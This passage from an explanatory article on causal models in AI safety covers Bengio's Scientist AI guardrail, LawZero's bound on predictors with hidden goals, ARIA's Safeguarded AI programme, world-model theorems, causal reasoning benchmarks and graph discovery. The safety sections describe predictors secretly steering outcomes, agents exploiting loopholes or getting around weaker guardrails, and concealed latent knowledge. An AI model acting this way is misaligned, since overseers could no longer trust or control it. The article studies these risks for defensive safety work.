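| Recovery if everyone is treated | 70% | 58% | 64% |
| Recovery if nobody is treated | 55% | 70% | 62.5% |
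| Effect of treatment, in points | +15 | −12 | +1.5 |

A system that settled on one theory would report either a large benefit or a large harm. The weighted average across the theories is a very small benefit, and the weights give a 50% chance that the treatment lowers the recovery rate. Bengio and colleagues object that ordinary training allows a network to assign all the probability to one of several equally good explanations.

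Data from more patients would not change these weights, but other evidence could. If dated records showed that doctors assessed severity before choosing a treatment, they would rule out the second theory.

The preference for short theories can count against a true one. A theory that includes frailty, which nobody recorded, is longer than one that leaves it out. Unless frailty left some trace in the data, the longer theory will be rated less probable, even if it is true. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, which would help if medical papers discuss frailty. They also acknowledge that the choice of language for expressing theories matters, since a theory that is short in one language may be long in another.

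### Blocking actions that might do harm

Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may build agents despite the risks, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the inference machine estimates the probability that the action would cause a specified harm. The guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold τ that people have chosen:

Block action a if Σ<sub>T</sub> P(harm | do(a), T) · P(T | D) > τ

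Suppose the threshold is 1% and an agent wants to change how a hospital orders its drugs. The chance of serious harm is 0.1% under theories with 95% of the weight, but 40% under a theory with the remaining 5%. The average is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.1%, so the guardrail blocks the change. A system that used only its most probable theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it.

The same averaging applies to ambiguous instructions. If a safety rule has several plausible readings and an action is dangerous under only one of them, the guardrail can still reject the action. This makes it harder for an agent to exploit a loophole in the wording.

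The calculation is only as good as the theories and probabilities that go into it. If the world model never finds a theory, the calculation leaves out any danger that only that theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues compare this search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. For smaller errors, they propose estimating how far off the probability could be and using a stricter threshold when the uncertainty is large. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it.

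### Which parts people could read

| Part of Scientist AI | Meant to be readable? |
|---|---|
| The causal theories | Yes, as statements and formulas |
| The network that proposes theories | No |
| The inference machine, another neural network | No |
| The explanation that accompanies an answer | Yes, and users can ask for more detail |

The inference machine is a neural network because answering questions from a theory is usually much harder than writing the theory down. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing the game well takes a large network. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains, but inferring rain from wet grass means considering every other possible cause, such as a sprinkler. The number of combinations of causes quickly becomes too large to check, so the network learns approximate answers, partly from artificial examples that the world model generates.

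Bengio and colleagues accept that the network's most precise answers will generally remain uninterpretable, just as a physicist can know the equations for flowing water and still be unable to say how she guesses where a splash will land. Users could question the system about any step in its explanation, and the researchers want training to favour explanations whose statements are consistent and reduce the uncertainty of the answer. But the theory is less closely tied to the answer than in a system whose mechanisms compute the forecast themselves, so a person could correct the theory and still get the old answer until engineers retrained the network.

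The theories may not be simple either. One could contain a machine-learning predictor as a mechanism, although the theory's length would lower its prior probability. The network will also tend to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory is hard to calculate with. Bengio and colleagues think this is why the system would use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules, as human scientists do. It also means that a theory may gain weight because the network can calculate with it easily.

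Researchers have built small versions of some of these parts. For example, they have trained generative flow networks, which generate objects with probability proportional to a score, to sample causal models roughly according to their posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say that this has worked only for short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems. In the short term, they plan to fine-tune an existing large model as a guardrail. The full design would require training a new system from scratch, and their 2025 paper is a plan for doing so.

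### LawZero's safety argument

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that develops the idea. LawZero introduced a formal safety argument in its press release of 2 July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a network trained in the right way is unlikely to have a hidden goal, even if nobody can read its computations.

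The design in LawZero's paper begins by converting the training data. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the converted data record only that the website made this claim at a certain time. Whether the Earth is flat is a separate, unobserved variable whose probability the system estimates. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts. Users can then ask what is true instead of what a person would say. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same idea, Bengio argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. LawZero's paper lists what the conversion must achieve but does not provide an algorithm for it.

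Structural causal models still define the correct answers. Every statement is a true-or-false variable with a mechanism, the prior favours short causal models, and the target is the average of the models' answers, weighted by each model's probability given the data. There are far too many statements to write down such a model in full, so the researchers treat it as a program that could return any statement's mechanism on request. The network, called the Predictor, learns to approximate the average without listing the models.

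A second component, the Explainer, comes closest to the world model of 2025. For each question, it proposes a few relevant statements, sometimes arranged in a graph. The Predictor estimates their probabilities and uses them in its answer. The user can see the statements, which are like a sketch of a proof. The Predictor can also answer without them.

### How consequence invariance works

The safety argument relies on a condition called consequence invariance. Training may penalise the Predictor for giving a probability that differs from the target, but it must not reward the Predictor for what happens in the world after someone releases its answer. For example, an election forecast can influence voters, so training must not favour one forecast because it leads to a preferred winner.

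Bengio and colleagues state the condition mathematically by swapping possible futures that share the same past and are equally probable under the prior. If σ is such a swap, Q is the Predictor and J is its training loss, then J(Q) = J(σQ). The swap must leave the loss unchanged, because nothing in training favors one of these futures over another.

Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The released forecast affects the next move, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes itself true. Accuracy doesn't determine which of these forecasts to give, so a predictor with a hidden goal could choose forecasts that steer the counter towards +5. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat the two sides of zero as mirror images. If it pushes the counter right at −3, it must push it left by the same amount at +3, so it cannot steer towards +5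 from both sides. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The researchers acknowledge this gap and say that consequence invariance is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm by more than an agreed amount even behind its guardrail. The researchers group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses. At any training step:

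P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> · R<sub>shell</sub>

R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C<sub>bad</sub> is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the chance would be no more than one in a million.

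The proof takes only a few lines of algebra because it assumes that C<sub>bad</sub> exists. The bound is useful only if both numbers are small. Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small C<sub>bad</sub>, because training has no direct signal towards dangerous Predictors. For R<sub>shell</sub>, the researchers argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, so its guardrail has to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

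That number is much too reassuring, because a network's errors are rarely independent. A guardrail that underestimated the danger of emotional dependence could misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. In an appendix, they note that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors barely affected the loss. Neither C<sub>bad</sub> nor R<sub>shell</sub> can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R<sub>shell</sub> is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

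In this version, the guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures both risks in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by α or more. On this scale, an increase of one percentage point counts for more when the risk is low than when it is near 50%. If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70, but a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. With α set at 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second.

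The argument also assumes that the Predictor's total added risk stays within the agreed limit, because even a perfect Predictor could release many answers that were acceptable individually but harmful together. The researchers measure this risk as an average over theories, which may miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. The argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or groups of interacting Predictors. The paper leaves empirical validation to future work.

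Explicit causal theories are thus less important to the safety argument than they were in 2025. Causal models define the target, and do-operations express what would happen if the system released an answer. The researchers also assume that the same mechanisms govern the past and the future, and that facts usually explain many people's claims more compactly than a separate explanation for each claim would. But the proof of the bound does not require anyone to write down or inspect a causal theory. The main reason to trust the system is now how it was trained, and a reader who wants to know why it gave a particular answer still depends on the Explainer.

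### Guaranteed safe AI and the ARIA programme

Another proposal uses a model of the world to check an AI system instead of training it to be honest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by the mathematician David Dalrymple and others, outlines three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

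The model could be something other than a causal graph, such as a set of differential equations for a power grid. The AI system may also stay opaque, because the proof is about its behaviour and can be much easier to check than to find. People would need to understand the model and the specification, since an error in either could make a valid proof worthless. Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm by averaging over theories, whereas a verifier would ideally guarantee that this probability stays below a limit, provided the model is right.

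Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, funds research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The programme's first plan, from early 2024, aimed to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies it. The programme's three areas were mathematical tools, machine learning to use those tools, and applications.

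In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the next phase of the machine-learning work. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities the team would have developed now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. He wanted to expand the tools instead, and suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration.

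The revised plan of May 2026 went further. Ammann, the new programme director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools. She thinks countries are less likely than before to agree on a gatekeeper in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

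Formal verification has worked on real systems. Ammann cites an earlier American defence programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks, including on a manned helicopter. Engineers could specify precisely how that software should behave. The new plan also includes fields such as epidemiology, where researchers may not know the causal structure. Ammann writes that in such fields it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. A model could pass that check and still leave out a confounder.

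The ARIA tools are also meant to handle cases where nobody can justify a single probability. A specification might set a maximum probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which resembles LawZero's comparison between releasing and withholding an answer. But ARIA's researchers want a certificate that others can check independently, while LawZero's guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimate.

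### Objections and replies

Critics of oracles, systems that only answer questions, have long argued that an accurate predictor may learn to make the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system trains on a fixed dataset, so the effects of its released answers cannot reward it during that training run. Those answers may still influence later systems, which could train on data from a world their predecessors helped to shape, but no training run would reward a Predictor for exploiting that influence.

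A network may also contain knowledge that it does not express. Alignment researchers call the problem of getting at this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". LawZero's design requires the Explainer's reasoning to consist of statements with consistent probabilities, so a misleading explanation should increase the training loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could hold beliefs that do not translate into such statements, and say they have only partly solved the problem. Their bound is still meant to make a dangerous hidden goal improbable, but it depends on the two numbers that nobody can yet measure.

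A less familiar objection is that the system might learn to treat "this is true" as another way of saying "people would say this", since most of the training data would record what people said. The researchers answer that the Explainer must always consider the truth of a claim as one possible cause of people making it. A drug's real effect, for instance, could explain trial results, textbooks and patients' reports at the same time. This answer works less well for a popular myth, because people copying one another can explain the claims just as compactly. The system would then need measurements to decide between the explanations. The researchers describe their view as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations.

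Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports two practical objections. Critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice as on paper, and they think it may arrive too late because leading systems improve quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that the new design need not cost more and that developers could build it in stages. He says in the interview that honesty requires changing only the training objective and how the data are processed. But his 2026 paper specifies a Predictor that does not start from an existing language model, which would make it harder to catch up. ARIA's change of plan supports the concern about timing, since progress in ordinary AI overtook part of a programme that was less than two years old.

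Companies also want systems that act, so one that only answers questions may not satisfy them. According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2025 paper warned that people could easily turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what would achieve a goal and carrying out its answers. LawZero's paper allows for agents that use the Predictor, with separate code choosing the actions and the guardrail checking them. Its theorem covers only the Predictor's own contribution to harm, so showing that such an agent is safe would require another argument.

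## The case that large networks learn causes without being designed to

LawZero's 2026 design works without a written causal theory. Some researchers go further and doubt that engineers need to build causal structure into AI systems at all. They argue that a system can do well in enough different situations only if it has learned what causes what, so training for good performance will produce causal knowledge as a by-product. Two theorems from Google DeepMind make this argument precise.

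### Why a robust agent must know causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a score. Its environment is a set of variables in a causal graph, some of which it observes. The decision affects the score but none of the variables that determine the score. Diagnosing a patient is a task of this kind, but treating her is not, because treatment changes her condition.

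Someone then sets a variable in the agent's environment to a new value, or alters it by a fixed rule, in all cases or in a random share of them. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. She has to work out how the treatment has affected the patients' diseases and symptoms without first trying out random decisions.

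The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the score that the best possible decisions would earn. According to the theorem, if an agent has no regret under any such change, its decisions are enough to work out the causal graph, and all the graph's probabilities, for every variable that influences the score directly or indirectly. The only exceptions are finely tuned worlds in which a variable's effects never alter the average score.

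An invented example shows how a system's decisions can reveal the direction of cause and effect. The system guesses whether a patient is in pain and scores a point if it is right. In the hospital's records, 75% of patients sleep badly. Of these, 80% are in pain, compared with 20% of those who sleep well, so 65% of all patients are in pain. The records fit either direction, since bad sleep could cause pain or pain could cause bad sleep. A researcher asks the system what it would guess about a patient, given no other information about her, if the hospital changed how everyone slept.

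| Change | If bad sleep causes pain | If pain causes bad sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sleeps badly | 80% in pain; best guess "pain" | 65% in pain; best guess "pain" |
| Everyone sleeps well | 20% in pain; best guess "no pain" | 65% in pain; best guess "pain" |

The system's guess in the second row shows which direction it assigns to the arrow. To measure the strength of the effect, the researcher adds a second change. Suppose everyone sleeps badly, and a painkiller removes all pain in a random share r of patients. If bad sleep causes pain, the share still in pain is 0.8 × (1 − r). This falls below half once r passes 37.5%, and the best guess switches to "no pain". A researcher who sees the switch at 37.5% can calculate the original 80%, since 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The proof extends this method to the whole graph by searching for the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

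Real agents make mistakes, so a second version of the theorem allows some regret. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt also show the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret.

### What the first theorem leaves open

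The condition is very demanding because the agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it never observes. The theorem does not establish whether any existing system meets this condition. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph.

The theorem also does not show that training will produce such an agent. A system that learned only from the hospital's sleep and pain records could not determine which column of the table is right, however large it was. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem within the problem of coping with new conditions. If the training data do not determine the direction of an arrow, the system cannot be robust to changes that depend on that direction. Pearl could therefore accept the theorem and still claim that passive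 data are not enough.

The result covers only decisions that don't change the world, which excludes most robots and software agents. Richens and Everitt thought they could remove this restriction because it mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by the phrase "even under mediation" in its title, extends the result to decisions that do change the world.

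Finally, the theorem covers interventions but not counterfactuals. The hospital's severely ill patient had either a 29% or a 71% chance of recovering with treatment, depending on which function was right. Both functions have the same graph and probabilities, so an agent with zero regret could still have no basis for choosing between them.

### Why a general agent must know what its actions do

The second theorem is about new goals instead of new conditions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that agents that pursue long and varied goals must have an internal model of the world. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model.

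Their agent moves through a finite set of states and always sees the state it is in. If it takes action a in state s, it reaches state s′ with probability P<sub>ss′</sub>(a), and these probabilities never change. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

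The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 50%, δ is 10% and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the true value. At depth 10,001, it is within 0.75 points. An agent that can pursue long enough goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails.

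The researchers obtain the estimates by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot is about to push a sticking door 100 times. It can aim for the door to open at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot chooses the likelier outcome. If it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 onwards, the door opens on about 70% of pushes.

The theorem does not extend to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues construct one that behaves perfectly whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could learn anything about them from its choices. They also tested their method for recovering these probabilities in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The agent there failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover it, but the recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average.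 They became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.1%, the same formula with depth 101 and δ at 10% allows an error of 0.47 percentage points, almost five times the probability. So a robot could count as competent while badly misjudging how often an action leads to a rare disaster.

The model is also less causal than the one in the first theorem. It predicts the next state from the present state and the action, so it covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it need not include the causal links between variables that change at the same moment. For example, an agent could plan perfectly from a joint forecast of tomorrow's sleep and pain without knowing which of them causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge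 than pursuing new goals.

Their proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the claim for agents that see only part of their environment. However, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" broadly, for video generators, simulators and predictors of many kinds, and that some would say any rule for choosing actions implicitly contains one.

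### Extracting a model is not the same as reading one

Richens and Everitt give AlphaFold as an example of opacity, because it predicts protein structures accurately but has not improved scientists' understanding of the underlying biochemistry. But they conclude that if a system is capable and robust enough, people can always extract an interpretable causal model of whatever it controls.

It is doubtful that the extracted models would be interpretable. To use the first theorem, a researcher needs a list of the variables, the scoring rule, and the agent's decisions under a huge range of hypothetical changes. The result is a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes has a table of 1,024 entries. The second theorem gives a list of transition probabilities, up to 2,000 for the simulated world with 20 states and five actions. A robot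 described by 30 on-off variables would have more than a billion states, and nobody could read the resulting list. Richens and Everitt leave efficient extraction methods to future work.

An extracted model also describes the world, not the agent's reasoning. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Correcting an extracted copy would change nothing in the agent, whereas a correction to a mechanism in an explicit design changes the system's recommendations. Researchers can also look for causal structure in a network's internal activity, which may show what the network actually uses.

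Extracting an agent's world model could still help with checking its safety. Guaranteed safe AI needs an accurate world model, and Richens and colleagues suggest taking it from the capable agent. A verifier could work with a table too large for any person to read. But the extracted model would contain the agent's errors about rare events, which a safety check is meant to catch.

### Whether causal questions need special mathematics

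The case for causal AI also rests on Pearl's view that there is no way to answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) disputes this, and takes its motto from the physicist David MacKay's advice to write down the probability of everything.

They use an example about aspirin. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches also last longer. If Z is the severity of the headache, T the dose and Y the duration, the model is:

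T = Z<sup>a</sup> · noise

Y = (Z<sup>b</sup> / T<sup>c</sup>) · noise

The number c measures how well aspirin works. In one illustration (a = 1.5, b = 2.68, c = 1), people who took twice the dose had headaches that lasted about 55% longer on average, but giving someone twice the dose would halve the expected duration. A model that only predicts duration from dose would therefore get the direction of aspirin's effect wrong.

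Pearl would express the second question with a do-operation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead write a probability model of two worlds, the observed one and another in which somebody assigns the doses. They mark the second world's variables with a star and assume that severity has the same distribution in both worlds, and that dose and severity affect duration in the same way. The only difference is that the assigned dose does not depend on severity:

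P(z\*, t\*, y\*) = P(z\*) · q(t\*) · P(y\* | z\*, t\*)

Here q is the rule that assigns the dose. Ordinary probability theory then gives the answer without special notation. The formula is the same as for the hospital where an intervention removed the doctors' habit and left the other two factors alone. Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard the do-notation as a convenient shorthand for specifying the second world.

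They handle counterfactuals in the same way, by having the two worlds share facts about one person. They think this gives an analyst useful freedom, whereas a structural causal model keeps all the noise the same when it computes a counterfactual. Some of that noise may come from small differences in how much of the drug each tablet contains, and there is little reason to think a different tablet would have deviated by the same amount. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, accepts the probabilistic approach for interventions but says counterfactuals need more complex machinery.

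One reply from causal inference is that data from the observed world are not enough to work out what happens in the second world. Fokoué, who was not answering Mlodozeniec and colleagues, calls it mathematically impossible to compute the effects of interventions from observational data without further assumptions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree, and they insist that these assumptions are substantial and that an analyst has to choose them carefully. In the aspirin model, the crucial assumption is that dose and severity affect duration in the same way in both worlds. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same claim when they call a mechanism independent. The two sides mostly disagree about whether to call such an assumption statistical or causal, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the dispute is largely about words.

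The choice of notation matters little for opacity, because the two-world model is still an explicit model whose assumptions anyone can read and dispute. The argument shows that designers do not need Pearl's notation, but it is no reason to expect a network to learn the second world on its own.

Fokoué also applies the impossibility result to language models. He says that systems trained only on observational data are provably restricted to associations, so any causal reasoning they appear to do must come from regularities in their training text. This claim is too strong, because the text includes reports of experiments, and developers now also train language models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, so part of their training data comes from the results of their own actions. The impossibility result does not apply to such data. Experiments are needed to determine whether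 the models have learned causes from it.

### Testing language models

In 2023 Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots", which may talk about causes without being causal. That year, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models had achieved record accuracy on tests of causal reasoning. Both claims can be true, because a model could pass many of these tests by repeating causal statements from its training text. For example, thousands of documents mention that altitude affects temperature.

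Two benchmarks from 2023 tried to exclude this kind of recall. Corr2Cause gave a model a set of correlations between unnamed variables and asked whether a causal claim followed from them. CLadder has about 10,000 problems covering all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program creates each problem by taking a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, choosing a question, calculating the correct answer and turning the problem into ordinary English. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 answered 52.2% correctly and GPT-4 62.0%, when guessing would have given about 50%.

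Both of those models are now old, but newer ones do not always do better. When *Epistemic Regret Minimization* tested a mix of old and new models on CLadder's intervention questions, the small GPT-5.4-nano relied on association alone in 47.6% of cases, more often than GPT-3.5.

Even a high score on CLadder would show only that a model can calculate correctly once it has the graph and the numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the problem statement supplies both. A question about the hospital would include the three arrows and the recovery rates, and the model would only have to apply the adjustment formula. People who ask a chatbot about a drug do not supply a graph, so the chatbot has to notice for itself that frailty might matter.

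Newer models may also have trained on CLadder, which has been public since 2023, and memorised its answers. *RE-IMAGINE* generates altered versions of existing problems so that a memorised answer no longer helps. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) instead proposes checking whether a model's answers remain consistent with one another when the question introduces a hypothetical change.

The newest results come from CounterBench, a 2025 benchmark of formal counterfactual questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026) tested several generations of OpenAI's GPT models on it and found that all of them scored at or near the 50% expected from guessing, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

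| System | Correct on CounterBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | 52.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after training on 4,000 examples | 63.0% |
| Random forest | 79.1% |

A random forest is a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It does no causal reasoning, so its score suggests that superficial patterns in the questions reveal many of the answers. The forest could learn these patterns from examples, whereas the GPT models answered without such training.

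That makes the GPT models' failure hard to interpret. They may be unable to handle this kind of counterfactual, or the program that wrote the questions may follow conventions that are clear only from its examples. The study's subtitle describes it as a case study in "the challenges of procedural generation", which means using a program to write test questions. Neither benchmark provides much evidence about how a model reaches its own decisions. A language model could solve every problem about a hospital's graph and still recommend treatments based on a correlation.

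### Scaling and the gap in capability

Supporters of scaling think that larger networks, more data and more computing power will make up for most remaining weaknesses, including those in causal reasoning. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* traces the idea to the computer scientist Rich Sutton. His "Bitter Lesson" is that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow how such programs reached a decision, but they were narrow and broke easily. Critics of explicitly building causal reasoning into AI see it as another attempt to build in human ways of thinking.

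The lesson applies most directly to causal models that people write by hand. A system that uses large amounts of computing power to search for causal models would be consistent with it.

Prominent researchers disagree about how far scaling will go. According to Transformer, there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not believe scaling language models alone will lead to human-level AI. Evidence about what large networks learn is also mixed. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board. Richens and Everitt say that when researchers altered this internal board, the model's predictions changed to match. Another network learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map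 was full of impossible routes.

The first theorem helps explain the difference. A network would need a correct map to keep giving good directions after arbitrary changes to the streets, but it can give good directions under ordinary conditions without one. Developers who rely on scaling therefore have to hope that training covers enough changes of the right kind.

Their strongest argument is that the alternatives are still limited. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, and several others are building separate world models. Oliver Cameron, who runs one of them, Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 language model. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic environments, but an AI agent can use them only for a few minutes and can do little more than walk around and jump. These systems are also large neural networks that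 people cannot read, so they would still be opaque even if they caught up.

Readable systems have an even narrower range. Unreasonable Labs, a start-up that combines language models with explicit symbolic reasoning, reported that its platform had designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers.

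Murphy's program gives a better idea of what explicit models can do. It learns equations for a small system from a few experiments that it chooses. Like Scientist AI, it takes a weighted average of the predictions of several candidate models. When none of the candidates predicts well, a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, suggests new ones. Murphy applied the program to simulated chemical reactions, blood glucose and a single nerve cell.

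The chemical task has seven inputs, such as temperature, acidity and the concentrations of different substances. Murphy shows three reactions for which the program had results from 15 experiments. For the first, it found the correct equation. For the second, it found the correct equation with some unnecessary factors, but its predictions were accurate enough to pass. For the third, it found the wrong equation and failed. A competing method passed on the third reaction with essentially the correct equation, plus some extra factors that made little difference.

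A chemist could read these equations and see which one is wrong. But each describes one reaction with seven inputs, while the language model that suggested them can answer questions on almost any subject. Murphy's program also depends on that model for new ideas, so a better language model would make the explicit part of his design more capable too.

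## Where the variables and the arrows come from

Murphy's program began with seven named inputs and could run a new experiment whenever its candidate equations gave different predictions. Engineers who want to build a causal model into an AI system usually start with less. If they have only a table of past records, they have to find out which arrows connect the columns. If they have only images or text, they also have to find out what the variables are.

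### One table, two graphs

The hospital's 1,000 records fit a graph in which severity (Z) influences who gets the treatment (X) exactly as well as one in which the treatment comes first and changes the severity. This is because the probability of any combination of severity, treatment and recovery (Y) splits into factors in either order:

Severity first: P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z)

Treatment first: P(x) · P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

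Half the patients are severely ill, and 80% of those get the treatment. Half of all patients get the treatment, and 80% of those are severely ill. Either way, 40% of all patients are both severely ill and treated, and half of these recover, which gives the 200 patients in the table. The two graphs also give the same numbers for every other cell.

Yet the treatment raises recovery by 15 points in the first graph and lowers it by 12 in the second. In the second graph, the treatment comes first and can make the disease severe, so adjusting for severity would hide that effect. The treatment still helps within each severity group, but it puts 80% of patients in the severe group, compared with 20% without it. A system with the wrong graph would recommend the wrong action, however many records it had.

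### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Data can rule out some graphs, because a missing arrow usually implies a pattern that can be checked. Suppose smoking causes coughing, coughing causes bad sleep, and there are no other connections. Smokers then sleep worse than non-smokers, but among people who cough equally, smokers and non-smokers sleep equally well. The same pattern would appear if both arrows pointed the other way, or if coughing caused both smoking and bad sleep. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent, and without further assumptions no amount of data can tell them apart.

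The pattern is different when two unconnected variables both have arrows into a third, which is called a collider. Suppose smoking and dust at work both cause coughing but are unrelated in the whole population. Among people who cough, those who don't smoke are more likely to work in dust, because their cough must have another cause. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same connections and the same colliders. In the hospital's graph every pair of variables is connected, so there are no colliders, and all six causal orderings of the three variables fit the data equally well.

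### Two ways to search for a graph

Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A computer that checked a billion graphs per second would take about 132 years to finish, so discovery methods need shortcuts.

Constraint-based methods use independences to eliminate connections. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. With smoking, dust, coughing and bad sleep as the variables, it would work like this:

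1. It connects every pair of variables with a line that has no direction, which makes six lines.
2. It removes the line between any two variables that are independent. Here, that is the line between smoking and dust.
3. It tests the remaining pairs again while holding other variables fixed, first one at a time and then in larger groups. Among people who cough equally, neither smoking nor dust is related to sleep, so two more lines go.
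4. It looks for colliders. Smoking and dust both connect to coughing, and they were independent before the algorithm held coughing fixed. Coughing must therefore be a collider, so both lines become arrows pointing at it.
5. It works out which other directions follow. If bad sleep caused coughing, coughing would be a collider between smoking and sleep, and these two would be related among people who cough equally. They are not, so the last arrow runs from coughing to sleep.

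The algorithm finds every arrow in this example. But on the hospital's table it would remove no lines and find no colliders, so it could not give any of the three connections a direction. An error in an early test can also lead to wrong arrows later.

Score-based methods rate whole graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion:

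score = ln P(data | graph) − (k / 2) · ln n

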